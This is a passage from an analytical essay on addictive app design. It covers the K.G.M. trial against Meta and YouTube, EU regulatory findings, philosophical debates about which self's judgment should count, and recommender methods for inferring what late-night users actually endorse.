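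Some of K.G.M.'s testimony describes engagement that she disowned. She said that when she tried to limit her YouTube use, "it wouldn't work and I just couldn't get off" (Fortune, 2026). Notifications gave her a "rush", and she went to the bathroom during school to check them. But YouTube's lawyer pointed to other sworn testimony in which she said she wasn't addicted to YouTube.

Both sides said that the plaintiff had a turbulent home life. The companies argued that she had turned to the platforms to cope with or escape her struggles (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Lawyers deliver closing arguments in landmark social media addiction trial*). Meta added that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. A psychiatrist called by the defence blamed genetics and outside stress (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff's Mental Health Struggles, Not Social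 Media*). YouTube's lawyer said that the family had never used YouTube Kids, its safety mode or its other tools (WTOP, 2026).

K.G.M.'s lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, used her home life to argue the opposite. He showed the jurors a picture of a lion and a herd of gazelles and said that lions go after the gazelles they think are weakest.

Her difficulties at home fit both explanations. They could have caused both her distress and her scrolling, in which case she might have been just as ill without Instagram. They could also have made her unusually susceptible to its design.

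### What the jurors had to decide

In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors answered yes to all seven questions. Two concerned design. Jurors found that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and that its negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five concerned warnings. Jurors found that Meta knew, or should reasonably have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users wouldn't realise this. They also found that Meta failed to warn users adequately, that a reasonable company would have warned them, and that the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm.

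The jury also found YouTube negligent. According to the Daily Journal, the jurors split 10–2 on negligence. Nine votes were enough.

None of the seven questions required Meta to have intended to addict anyone. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, which resembles Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence. Ignorance isn't necessarily a defence, because "should have known" is enough.

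A substantial factor in causing harm doesn't have to be the only cause. Lanier illustrated this with a cupcake, which contains very little baking soda but needs it to rise. Meta, by contrast, said the jury only had to decide whether K.G.M.'s struggles would have existed without Instagram, and claimed they would have. Lanier's example also shows why the jury didn't need to calculate Instagram's share of the harm, since it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the rising is due to the baking soda.

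The jury awarded $3 million in compensation. It then found clear and convincing evidence that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", and added $3 million in punitive damages. In California, malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety, so this finding doesn't imply that anyone wanted to hurt the plaintiff. Allcott and colleagues' 2026 brief describes the companies as liable for "deliberately designing" addictive platforms. That description goes further than the negligence questions, although the finding behind the punitive damages comes closer to it.

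### What internal documents can add

Behavioural data can show that an app keeps people longer when their self-control is weak. The data can't show whether anyone at the company knew this, but internal documents sometimes can.

Lanier showed the jurors a Meta study called Project Myst, which surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents. By his account, reported by Fortune (2026), it found that children who had experienced trauma or stress were particularly vulnerable to addiction, and that parental supervision and controls made little difference. The finding about controls weakens YouTube's argument that families should have used the available tools, though the study was Meta's. The finding about trauma suggests that Meta knew which children were most at risk, but it also fits the defence's story, because unhappy children may use Instagram more as an escape.

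Jurors also saw Google documents that likened some of the company's products to a casino, and an exchange between Meta employees. Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms to drugs* quotes the exchange from a 5,807-page filing in related litigation. A senior researcher wrote that Instagram "is a drug", and a colleague replied, "LOL, I mean, all social media. We're basically pushers". The exchange shows that people inside Meta made the comparison, but not that they meant it literally or that anyone in charge of the feed agreed.

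A document has to connect a company's knowledge of a weakness to a decision to show that the company chose to use it. YouTube's slides about autoplay and sleep come closer to this than the "pushers" exchange does, because autoplay is a feature the company could change. Jurors and readers also have to consider that plaintiffs' lawyers pick the most damaging passages.

The companies dispute the conclusions people draw from these documents. Mark Zuckerberg testified that because Instagram is valuable, "people will want to use it more", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). His reasoning resembles the revealed-preference argument and has the same weakness. After the verdict, Meta said that teenage mental health is too complex to link to a single app. Google's spokesman called YouTube "a responsibly built streaming platform,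 not a social media site", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

### Appeals and settlements

On 9 June 2026, the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict. She found substantial evidence that Meta's design features harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Meta and Google filed notices of appeal in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Meta says the case improperly gets around Section 230 and the First Amendment. If Meta wins on those grounds, the appeal will not decide whether Instagram harmed K.G.M.

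K.G.M.'s case was a test case for more than 3,000 others in the same California proceeding, but the companies have since kept other test cases away from juries. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled with the next plaintiff in July, and that the plaintiff then dropped the case against Meta. All four companies settled with two more teenagers before opening statements in November. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor whom Bansal interviewed, thinks the companies have decent defences on causation, because it is hard to show that a specific feature harmed a specific person. He thinks they are settling because they don't trust juries to accept such a nuanced argument.

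The largest settlement came in August 2026, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to end claims by 52 attorneys general from US states and territories and the District of Columbia. Meta denied the allegations. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the company will also restrict teenagers' late-night access and limit their daily time on its apps. Although the states had accused Meta of designing addictive features, these two terms work like compulsory commitment devices. They stop a teenager from scrolling past the limit but don't change what the ranking model optimizes for before then.

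The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children. That case was mainly about sexual exploitation, so it has little bearing on why people scroll for too long.

### The European rules

European Union law lets regulators act before anyone has proved an injury in court. Three sets of rules could apply to a video app, each with a different test.

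Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Distorting behaviour can be the system's "objective" or just its "effect", and under the Act's preamble the company need not have intended the harm. But the word "purposefully" makes it unclear whether the ban covers a notification system that learned by trial and error to send alerts at 11:40 pm.

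The same article bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", if significant harm is at least reasonably likely. This list covers a 13-year-old's trouble stopping if it is due to her age, but not the ordinary present bias of the 11 pm user if she is a healthy adult with an ordinary job, however well the app has learned to exploit it. One late night is also unlikely to amount to significant harm, though years of lost sleep might.

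A broader rule, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), bars platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". The rule doesn't require harm or intent and isn't limited to listed vulnerabilities, so a regulator could argue that autoplay impairs a free decision by relying on users' inertia. But the article's examples are about steering choices, such as making a service harder to cancel than to sign up for. The article also excludes practices that EU consumer or data-protection law already covers.

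For addictive design, the European Commission has relied on a different part of the DSA, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The Commission only has to find that a platform handled such a risk inadequately, not that a user was injured.

It has announced three preliminary findings on these lines in 2026:

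- **TikTok, February.** The Commission found that rewarding users with new content through infinite scroll could push them into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, notes that the fine could reach 6% of global turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".
- **Facebook and Instagram, July.** The Commission told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face fines of up to $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*.
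- **TikTok, November.** The Commission found that TikTok had failed to deal adequately with the risk that its "For You" feed leads people into harmful "rabbit holes". As Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, explains, it was especially worried about young people and vulnerable adults repeatedly seeing content that can damage their mental health.

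The Commission can treat autopilot and akrasia alike because either could create the risk. Its November finding also covers what the feed shows people, a subject K.G.M.'s lawyers had to leave out of their argument.

The American and European tests compare as follows:

| Rule | Does it require intent? | Does it require harm? | Could an adult's ordinary present bias be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California negligence | No | Yes, to the plaintiff | Possibly |
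| California punitive damages | Malice, oppression or fraud | Yes, to the plaintiff | Possibly |
| AI Act: manipulative techniques | Unclear, but not intent to harm | Significant harm, actual or likely | Possibly |
| AI Act: vulnerabilities | No | Significant harm, actual or likely | No |
| DSA: deceptive interfaces | No | No | Possibly |
| DSA: systemic risks | No | A risk is enough | Yes, if the risk is serious |

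### What the 70% measures

The K.G.M. jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* lists only these two companies and requires their shares to total 100%, so the jurors could not assign a share to K.G.M.'s own choices, her family, her genes, TikTok or Snap. The percentages therefore don't divide responsibility between user and design, which researchers have struggled to do, and can't be compared with the 31% of use that Allcott and colleagues attribute to self-control problems.

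If the verdict survives the appeals, Meta and Google are legally responsible for harm to one young woman under California's negligence standard. The verdict doesn't establish how much of her time on the apps was due to their design. Jurors could have found Instagram a substantial factor in her depression whether its design added twenty minutes a day or three hours. They also didn't have to decide which of those hours she endorsed, which is a separate question because a teenager can be harmed during hours she is glad to spend and can regret hours that do her no lasting damage.

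The European cases could produce better evidence on this. If Meta has to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll in the EU but keeps them elsewhere, researchers could compare how use changes in the two places. Before the features disappear, researchers would need to start asking users which minutes of use they endorse.

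## Which self's judgment should count?

Suppose a company stops trying to lengthen sessions and wants only to serve the 11 pm user well. It knows that she planned to stop at 11:10 and that she now wants another video. It must either play the next clip, following the judgment she is making now, or stop, following the one she made ten minutes ago. More data about her won't remove this choice, because both judgments are hers.

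### Ahab and the hot iron

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Schelling (1982) asks which side a bystander should take in such a conflict. He begins with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has severed Captain Ahab's leg, and the ship's blacksmith comes to seal the stump with a red-hot iron. Ahab knows what an untreated wound would do to him, but he begs the men not to burn him. Three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith seals the wound. Later in the film, Ahab shows no regret and bears no grudge.

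Nobody doubts that the sailors did the right thing, even though Ahab was conscious, informed and clear about what he wanted. Schelling says people sometimes behave as if two selves took turns in command, but he doesn't commit himself on whether the selves are real. This behaviour differs from an ordinary change of mood. Most travellers who expect to want a film tonight make sure their hotel room has a television. Schelling asks for a room without a television because he expects to want the late film, and he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

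Schelling sorts the states in which people lose command of themselves, and the one that fits a video app is "capture". His examples include being glued to television, absorbed in a novel or caught in a mathematical puzzle. Sometimes an interruption is enough to free people from capture, but at other times they are as sneaky as addicts about getting back to the activity. His earlier essay, *The intimate contest for self-command*, describes a man who keeps watching television although he knows he will wake in a cold sweat, unprepared for a meeting on which much of his career depends.

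Bystanders usually side with the self that made the plan. If a friend asks you to keep him from driving drunk, the sober friend who asked is also the one you will answer to tomorrow. Schelling at first thought Ahab's case was just as easy, but he came to doubt it. If somebody hurts another person to save your life, your thanks don't prove that they did right. A comfortable person's claim that he would want the iron doesn't prove much either, since he isn't about to feel it. Schelling imagines thanking the men, then learning that his other leg needs burning too and wondering whether to withdraw his thanks in case they take them as permission. He concluded that he couldn't weigh an hour of extreme pain against the rest of a life, any more than he could weigh one person's pain against another's survival, and that in Ahab's case he was simply taking sides.

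He also admitted that he was biased towards dismissing the person who refuses to get up in the morning. "I write only when I am awake", he explained, so the self that might prefer bed went unrepresented. In the 11 pm user's case, the long-run self is the one that wants to sleep, but a similar bias applies. People mostly write about late-night watching, regulate it and answer surveys about it during the day, when they aren't absorbed in a video.

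### Why side with the long-run self?

The usual reasons for favoring the long-run self's judgment are all weaker than they look: that self is calmer, sees more of the consequences and has to live with them.

The user is certainly calmer when she plans. At 11:00 she compares sleep with videos in general, but at 11:40 one particular video is playing in front of her. Schelling compares an overstimulated person's preferences to a map with some places lit so brightly that the rest might as well be dark. But people can also be calm because they don't feel what is at stake. As a boy, Schelling admired a polar explorer who had toughened himself against the cold, so he went to bed each night with one blanket too few. He made that decision while he was warm. When he woke up cold, he cursed his earlier self and resolved to put the blanket back, but at the next bedtime he was warm again and made the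 same decision.

Planners may also see some consequences more clearly, and others less clearly, than they will when it is time to act. Schelling wonders whether a man who resolves to run three miles before breakfast is thinking of his long-term health or has just forgotten how unpleasant running is. The user who plans at 11:00 to stop at 11:10 may likewise have forgotten how flat the end of a bad day feels without something to watch.

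She will live with the consequences of either choice. Continuing will leave her tired tomorrow, but stopping will take away the only pleasant hour of her day tonight, and her plan may have ignored that.

A better argument comes from the present-bias model. Suppose the earlier user with a β of 0.5 chooses every night whether to continue a session that brings 6 units of pleasure that night and 10 units of tiredness the next day. At 11:40, β halves the next day's tiredness to 5, so stopping is worth 5 − 6 = −1 to her and she would refuse. But suppose she were offered a rule that stopped her both tonight and tomorrow night. Tomorrow's pleasure and the tiredness that follows are both in the future, so β halves the net benefit of stopping tomorrow from 4 to 2. The rule is worth −1 + 2 = +1 to her, so she would accept it even in the middle of a session.

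This avoids Schelling's difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to weigh one self's pleasure against another's tiredness. By her own judgment at 11:40, she is better off with a general rule. The rule has to last longer when tonight's video is unusually good. If the video is worth 9, stopping tonight is worth −4, and she would want the rule to cover at least three more ordinary nights. She would most like a rule that starts tomorrow, but tomorrow she would again want to start the next day, and many such plans fail this way.

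The argument supports rules more than it supports any particular refusal. It also assumes that present bias is what divides her, and that her plan gives full weight to the pleasure of watching.

### Why side with the momentary self?

In *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation*, Cowen (1991) sees no reason to presume that the long-run self should prevail. He calls the two selves "rule-oriented" and "impulsive" because calling either one rational would prejudge which should prevail. He accepts that people who abuse alcohol or hard drugs may need the rule-oriented self to prevail. But someone who always thwarts her impulses can become frustrated and rigid, and the impulsive self provides much of life's fun.

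Cowen's extreme case is Immanuel Kant, who regulated his meals, study and bedtime to the minute. Kant told his servant to wake him at five every morning and never let him sleep longer, however hard he pleaded. On his evening walk he tried not to perspire or breathe through his mouth. Kant's biographer saw in this a painful anxiety that eventually controlled him. Cowen thinks workaholics, compulsive exercisers and tightwads have milder forms of the same problem.

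Cowen also denies that only the rule-oriented self can plan. During the Second World War, the sociologist Robert Merton studied people who bought war bonds after hearing appeals on the radio. Some telephoned at once to commit themselves before they had second thoughts. Similarly, a user who switches off her screen-time limit at midnight for the next month is trying to commit her daytime self. The philosopher Jon Elster had suggested identifying the authentic self as the one that plans ahead and restricts the other's choices, but this test fails if both selves can do that.

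Cowen acknowledges that he relies on argument and anecdote, and the available evidence on phones doesn't suggest that many users are as strict with themselves as Kant was. The limits that participants set in the *Digital Addiction* experiment, if strictly applied, would still have left them about an hour and forty minutes a day of social media and browsing, which is hardly tyrannical. Individual users may still be too hard on themselves, especially those who count every evening without a purpose as wasted.

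The judge and legal scholar Posner (1997), in *Are We One Self or Multiple Selves?*, distinguishes a current self from a future-oriented self but declines to rank them. His distinction closely resembles Thaler and Shefrin's between doer and planner, though they side with the planner, whom they regard as the rational one. Posner points out that a person can also be too concerned with the future, for instance by turning down a risky, exciting job for a dull and secure one. Read (2006), in *Which side are you on?*, likewise treats self-command as a matter for ethics. Unlike a scholar, a recommender can't leave the selves unranked, because it has to choose what to show next.

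One possible answer is a compromise between the selves. Sebo (2014), in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, imagines someone who cares slightly more about work when at work and slightly more about family when at home. Each "self" would gain from cooperating with the other, so both might adopt the standpoint of "me as a person", who values work and family equally. At home he would rather leave for work at ten, but from that shared standpoint he leaves at nine. Sebo argues that akrasia isn't always irrational, because it can be rational to act for the part of oneself currently in control, but that people usually have strong reasons to keep to the compromise.

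Schelling was less hopeful about bargains between selves that are never present at the same time. Nobody is there to decide what a fair split would be, either. If the rule were to split the difference, a user who plans on ten minutes but in the moment would take seventy would get forty. A company that knew the rule could raise that figure by making the feed more gripping.

### Can it be rational to ignore your better judgment?

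Most of these arguments assume that the user is at least less rational when she acts against her better judgment. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly challenged this assumption in a 2000 article. *acting rationally* (2019) retells her main example. Emily is doing a PhD in chemistry and believes that she should finish it, but she feels dissatisfied and unmotivated. She has good reason to feel this way, because her talents lie elsewhere and the programme doesn't fit her interests, but she never considers these facts when she deliberates. One day she quits on an impulse and thinks herself irrational for doing so. She understands why she left only years later. According to Arpaly, Emily was more rational to quit than she would have been to stay.

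Arpaly argues that people often act for good reasons without deliberating. This is her reply to the obvious objection that Emily was just lucky, since nobody can act for reasons she doesn't know she has. A tennis player has no time to think about some of her shots, yet we call them brilliant. People also change their minds after long exposure to evidence they have never consciously weighed.

*Rational Akrasia* (2009), a discussion of Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue*, explains why she isn't advising anyone to act against their best judgment. It draws on her distinction between an account of what is rational and an instruction manual for being rational. Advice to act against your best judgment may correctly describe the rational course, but you can't follow it, because accepting it would only change your judgment.

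A recommender, though, can show the user another comedy while she says she should be asleep, without paradox. Arpaly's argument is therefore more useful to the company than to the user, and easier for the company to abuse. Any platform could claim that its users are like Emily, and that they have better reasons to scroll than to regret it.

Emily's impulse deserved respect because it was sensitive to the facts. If the programme had suited her, she presumably wouldn't have been so unhappy in it. The 11 pm user might be similar if she stays up watching comedies after lonely days and goes to bed early after good ones, even though she thinks comedies are a waste of time. If she watches for just as long no matter how her day went or how poor the videos are, her watching isn't responding to anything that would justify it. A platform could look for such patterns in its records, but it would still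 have to assume that loneliness is a good reason to watch comedies and that a catchy thumbnail isn't.

### What if she wants to want something else?

Brown proposes instead that a recommender should help people act on their second-order desires. Brown calls the match between these desires and what a person does "volitional alignment", and treats it as one dimension of authenticity. The standard is aspirational because who someone really is depends on what she reflectively endorses, even if she never lives up to it. Ten years of watching until midnight wouldn't make the habit part of who a user is if she disowned it throughout.

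Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires from second-order desires, which are about other desires. His critics ask why being about another desire should give a desire more authority. A user who wants to watch a clip may wish she didn't, and may also wish she were less puritanical about clips. If each desire needs a higher one to back it, the series never ends. If the series stops at the second order, those desires must get their authority from something other than their level. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no further question arises. But a decisive commitment might just be a strong second-order desire, and strength was not supposed to give a desire its authority.

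In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson proposed looking at what people value rather than what they want to want. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath without seeing any value in doing so. On Watson's view, the urge has no authority because she doesn't judge it worth acting on, and she doesn't need a second desire opposing it. This works better for a recommender because "Is this a good use of your evening?" is easier to answer than "Do you want to want this?", and the answer doesn't need a higher-level desire to support it.

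Watson later conceded that people sometimes wholeheartedly do what they don't think best, because they love doing it. A user might say, "It's a complete waste of time, and I wouldn't give it up." She thinks sleep would be better but doesn't disown the watching. An app that went by her value judgments would stop her. One that went by Frankfurt's test would let her carry on, which seems to be the better answer in her case.

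Neither test deals well with standards that other people have pressed on someone. The lawyer in Brown's example would rather paint, but chose her career to please her parents. She doesn't reflectively endorse being a lawyer, so volitional alignment gives the right result. But suppose her parents had also made her ashamed of wanting to paint. Her second-order desires and her values would then both favour the law, and a recommender that followed them would hide the painting videos. Brown's account has a second dimension, self-understanding, which would require her to see where her shame came from. That is a sensible addition, but an app can't easily check whether she does.

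Schelling also worried that if people could legally bind themselves to self-restraint, employers, judges and spouses could demand that they do so. He cites a judge in Los Angeles who offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilised. Pressure to install a screen-time limit is far less serious, but a limit set because an employer insisted on it is poor evidence that the user endorses it.

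An app that served only declared desires would also miss what people don't yet know about themselves. Brown describes how Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". If both services had first asked what she wanted, she probably wouldn't have named these. So although Brown considers behaviour a poor guide to second-order desires, it may sometimes help people form them. Brown proposes that platforms tell users which group they seem to resemble and ask whether they would like more of what that group watches. The explanation has to be accurate, since someone who sees such content only because of her neighbourhood could draw the wrong conclusion about herself.

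### Can economists avoid choosing a self?

Some economists have tried to judge people's welfare without deciding which self is the real one. In 2009, B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed ranking one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. The relevant circumstances are those that shouldn't affect how good the options are, such as when she chooses or the order in which she sees them. If her choices conflict across these circumstances, the criterion doesn't rank the options.

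In the present-bias model, suppose again that one more video means 10 units of tiredness and that β is 0.5. If the video is worth 4 to the user, she rejects it both in the morning, when she weighs 4 against 10, and at 11:40, when she weighs 4 against 5, so stopping is better by this criterion. If it is worth 12, she accepts it at both times, so watching is better. If it is worth between 5 and 10, she rejects it in the morning and accepts it at night, and the criterion can't rank the two. This middle range is where she breaks her plans, so the criterion fails in the cases where a recommender most needs it.

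The criterion does better with general rules. If every night's video is worth 6, she prefers never watching to always watching, both in the morning and at 11:40, so the criterion can rank "never" above "always". But it can't rank "never" against "never, starting tomorrow", because she would choose "never" in the morning and "never, starting tomorrow" at night.

Bernheim and Rangel also allow economists to discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. If the user thinks it is 11:15 when it is 11:40, her decision to keep watching doesn't count. But present bias isn't obviously a misunderstanding. She may know exactly how tired she will be and mind it less than she did this morning.

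A more common approach in behavioural economics is to estimate a person's biases, remove them and treat what is left as what she really wants. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that this assumes there is a rational agent with consistent preferences inside each error-prone person, and that psychology gives us no reason to believe in one. They consider a cafeteria customer who takes whichever dessert is at the front. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he might still want cake more when he sees it first. There would then be no error to remove, and no fact about which dessert he truly prefers.

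The 11 pm user might be like this too. She could value sleep more in the morning and comedy more at night without making a mistake at either time. Setting β to 1 would then favor her morning preferences, although it looks like a neutral correction. The objection doesn't apply to a user who misjudged the time or believed a misleading title, since those are ordinary mistakes. It also allows the user to call her own late nights a lapse, but it doesn't allow an economist to do so just because her choices are inconsistent.

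Sugden instead proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not those people's preferences are consistent. For an app, that would mean leaving the user free to watch or stop, without trying to work out which she would choose if she were more rational.

### What should the app show at 11:10?

Suppose the app can show the user either a gripping clip or a screen that says her ten minutes are up. She planned to stop, but right now she would like the clip.

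| Standard | What the app should show |
|---|---|
| The long-run self | The stop screen |
| A balance between the selves | The clip if she has kept to her limit all week, the stop screen if she has overrun it every night |
| The reasons she actually has | The clip if company or a laugh would do her good, the stop screen if she is only hooked |
| Her second-order desires | The stop screen if she wishes the clip didn't tempt her, the clip if she is happy that it does |
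| Her values | Whichever she thinks is the better use of her evening |
| Choices that never conflict | The stop screen if she would reject the clip at any hour, the clip if she would always accept it, and otherwise no answer |
| No hidden preference | A choice between the two, with neither starting by itself |

None of these standards requires the app to play the clip merely because she is likely to watch it. Several depend on facts that the app doesn't have and could learn only by asking her. Her answer at 11:10 would come from the self that wants the clip, so asking her then would favour that self.

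Schelling notes that anyone who tries to identify the authentic self has to consider how likely each error is and how much harm it would do. A company that is unsure whether a user really wants to stop can make the same comparison. If the app shows a stop screen to someone who really wants to go on, she loses the second it takes to dismiss it. If it plays the clip to someone who really wants to stop, she may lose an hour. So a dismissible stop screen seems the best guess, even for a company that gives both selves equal standing. The same reasoning doesn't justify a lock she never asked for, because if the lock were a mistake, she would lose the whole evening's enjoyment.

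### Does a choice count for less if someone engineered the moment?

Now suppose the system has learned that when this user is about to stop, she rarely resists clips of near-misses on motorways. It has saved one for 11:10, and she watches it.

Her choice is now much weaker evidence of what she values. When a person picks something from an ordinary menu, we can usually assume she would have picked differently if it had been worse for her. Here the system selected the clip for its ability to hold her attention at that moment, so she would probably have watched it whether or not it was worth her time.

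Her pleasure doesn't count for less, however. If the clip gives her 6 units of enjoyment, they are worth as much as 6 units from a lecture. She also keeps the right to decide how she spends her evening. If she lost that right whenever someone manipulated her, a company could gain the right to overrule her by manipulating her first.

Cowen's article suggests a reason to be wary of discounting engineered choices. Shops place tempting goods where customers will pass them, hand out free samples and offer easy credit. Most choices are made in surroundings that someone has designed, so a rule that dismissed every engineered choice would leave few to count. He adds that marketing that weakens people's discipline may do more good than harm if they have too much of it. For example, a workaholic might benefit from a clip that kept them on the sofa for another half hour.

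But Cowen's defence applies to people with too much self-control, such as workaholics, and a system that selects for weak self-control by looking for people who can't stop will probably find few of them. He also concedes that someone who still wants discipline may be worse off for failing at it, in which case the marketing has only given her a desire she can't satisfy.

Companies can engineer plans as well as impulses. An app for reducing screen time might open with an alarming estimate of how many years of her life she will lose to her phone, then ask her to set a strict limit and buy a subscription. Her decision would be a long-run judgment, made calmly at ten in the morning, but it would deserve some of the same suspicion as the choice to watch the clip.

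Engineered choices are a particular problem for Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. The user with a β of 0.5 rejects a video worth 4 at any hour, so the criterion ranks stopping above watching. Suppose the system then presents the video in a way that makes tomorrow seem more remote and lowers her β to 0.3. The 10 units of tiredness now feel like 3, and she accepts the video. Because her choices conflict, the criterion no longer ranks stopping above watching. A company could therefore avoid any unfavourable ranking by finding one situation in which the user gives in. To prevent this, economists would have to exclude manipulated choices, which they can't identify from the choices alone.

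In the hypothetical experiment with two feeds, the average user without a limit tool overran her plan by 20 minutes on the neutral feed and by 50 on the optimised one. The first 20 minutes reflect a disagreement between her own judgments, and what she wanted at the time deserves some weight. The same is true of the extra 30 minutes on the optimised feed if they came from better videos. But if they came from a system that had learned when she couldn't stop, the company can't defend them by saying that she chose to watch, and would need other evidence that she was glad to.

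## What can a recommender do when a user's selves disagree?

A company can ask the 11 pm user whether she was glad to keep watching, which is the simplest way to find out. It could also infer what she values from her behaviour, take instructions from her, or let her decide in advance when to stop. These methods give weight to different judgments she makes, so a company that picks one is partly choosing between her selves.

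### Asking her

Many platforms already ask users what they think of the content they see. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where staff from seven large platforms compared notes with academics. Five of the seven used surveys about individual items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth the user's time.

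Like YouTube, several platforms train models to predict the survey answers of users who don't respond. One platform said its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with real answers. At that correlation, a video whose predicted score is two standard deviations above average will typically get a real score only 0.4 standard deviations above average. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that adding survey answers to the ranking can increase retention (how many users keep coming back).

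A company that ranks by survey answers has a reason to improve the answers without making users any better off. It could send the survey straight after a funny clip. Timing matters even if nobody manipulates it. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) compared several algorithms by the ratings people gave as they went along and by how satisfied they were in hindsight. Algorithms with higher ratings did not always leave people more satisfied. Ratings during a session are closer to the momentary self's judgment than a survey the next morning, which is closer to the long-run self's.

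A survey about the whole evening would measure endorsement better than one about a single video. But Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to the ranking seldom affect overall satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. If a company tests a change for two weeks, such a survey will usually not show whether the change helped.

Platforms also score items for quality, for example by penalising clickbait. These scores are the same for every viewer, so they reflect the judgment of the platform or its raters, not of any of the user's selves. They can still be good for business. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but more than recovered after three months. Facebook used fewer quality scores for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years.

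### Watching whether she comes back

Results like these suggest that people return to what they value. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) build a recommender on this idea in *System-2 Recommenders*. The title refers to psychology's distinction between fast, impulsive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The researchers, who worked at Meta, assume that a useful session keeps bringing a user back for a long time, while one that merely leaves her wanting more brings her back only briefly.

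In their model, the rate at which she opens the app is

Visit rate = base rate + the sum, over past sessions, of [a₁ × b₁ × e^(−b₁s) + a₂ × b₂ × e^(−b₂s)]

Here s is the time since a session, a₁ is the average number of further visits the session triggers through impulse, and a₂ is the average number it triggers because it was useful. The impulse effect fades at rate b₁ and the usefulness effect at rate b₂, and the model requires b₁ to be larger than b₂.

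Suppose b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1, as in most of the paper's simulations, and we measure time in days. An evening of gossip has an a₁ of 0.4 and an a₂ of 0.1, and an evening of lectures has these values reversed. Each directly triggers half a visit on average, so a platform that only counts visits can't tell them apart. But immediately afterwards, the gossip adds 1.7 to the user's daily visit rate and the lectures add 0.8. A day later, the gossip adds 0.07 and the lectures add 0.15. The timing of her visits therefore shows which evening was more useful.

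Agarwal and colleagues prove that, given enough data and some technical conditions, a platform can recover both effects if they fade at different speeds. In their simulations, ranking by estimated usefulness gave users as much benefit as possible. Ranking by a mixture of usefulness and moreishness gave them about half as much, even when the two conflicted only slightly. But they generated the simulated users from the same model, so the simulations can't show whether real people behave this way.

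If the two effects fade equally fast, the method fails. A harder problem is that an effect that fades slowly may not be useful. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, three weeks of payments changed people's use for weeks afterwards, probably through habit. A habit of watching gossip could likewise bring the user back for weeks, and the method would treat this as a sign that she values gossip. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they leave long-term addictive behaviour out of the model. They also leave out the influence of other users, so a student who returns to TikTok only because her friends are there would look satisfied. The method can also underrate useful videos, since someone who learns from one how to fix her tap has no reason to come back.

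The method also needs a lot of data. One simulation used about a million sessions from a single user, which would take about 140 years to collect from someone who opened an app 20 times a day. A platform could pool data from similar users, but it would first have to know which users are similar. The proof also assumes that what a user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before, but real recommenders learn from every visit.

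### Comparing her choices with her ratings

*Recommendation and Temptation* gets at the same distinction by comparing what people choose with how they rate it. It gives each item an enrichment, u, which is its real value to the user, and a temptation, v, which is its immediate appeal. Her choices and ratings both depend on a mixture of the two:

Choice score = c × u + (1 − c) × v

Rating score = f × u + (1 − f) × v

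The method relies on f being larger than c, meaning that people weigh real value more heavily when they rate something than when they choose it. This is plausible, since rating usually involves more reflection.

Suppose c is 0.25 and f is 0.75:

| Video | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Documentary | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gossip | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

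The platform sees only behaviour that reflects the last two columns, but if it knows c and f, it can solve for the other two columns. The gossip must be very tempting, because people choose it eagerly but rate it poorly.

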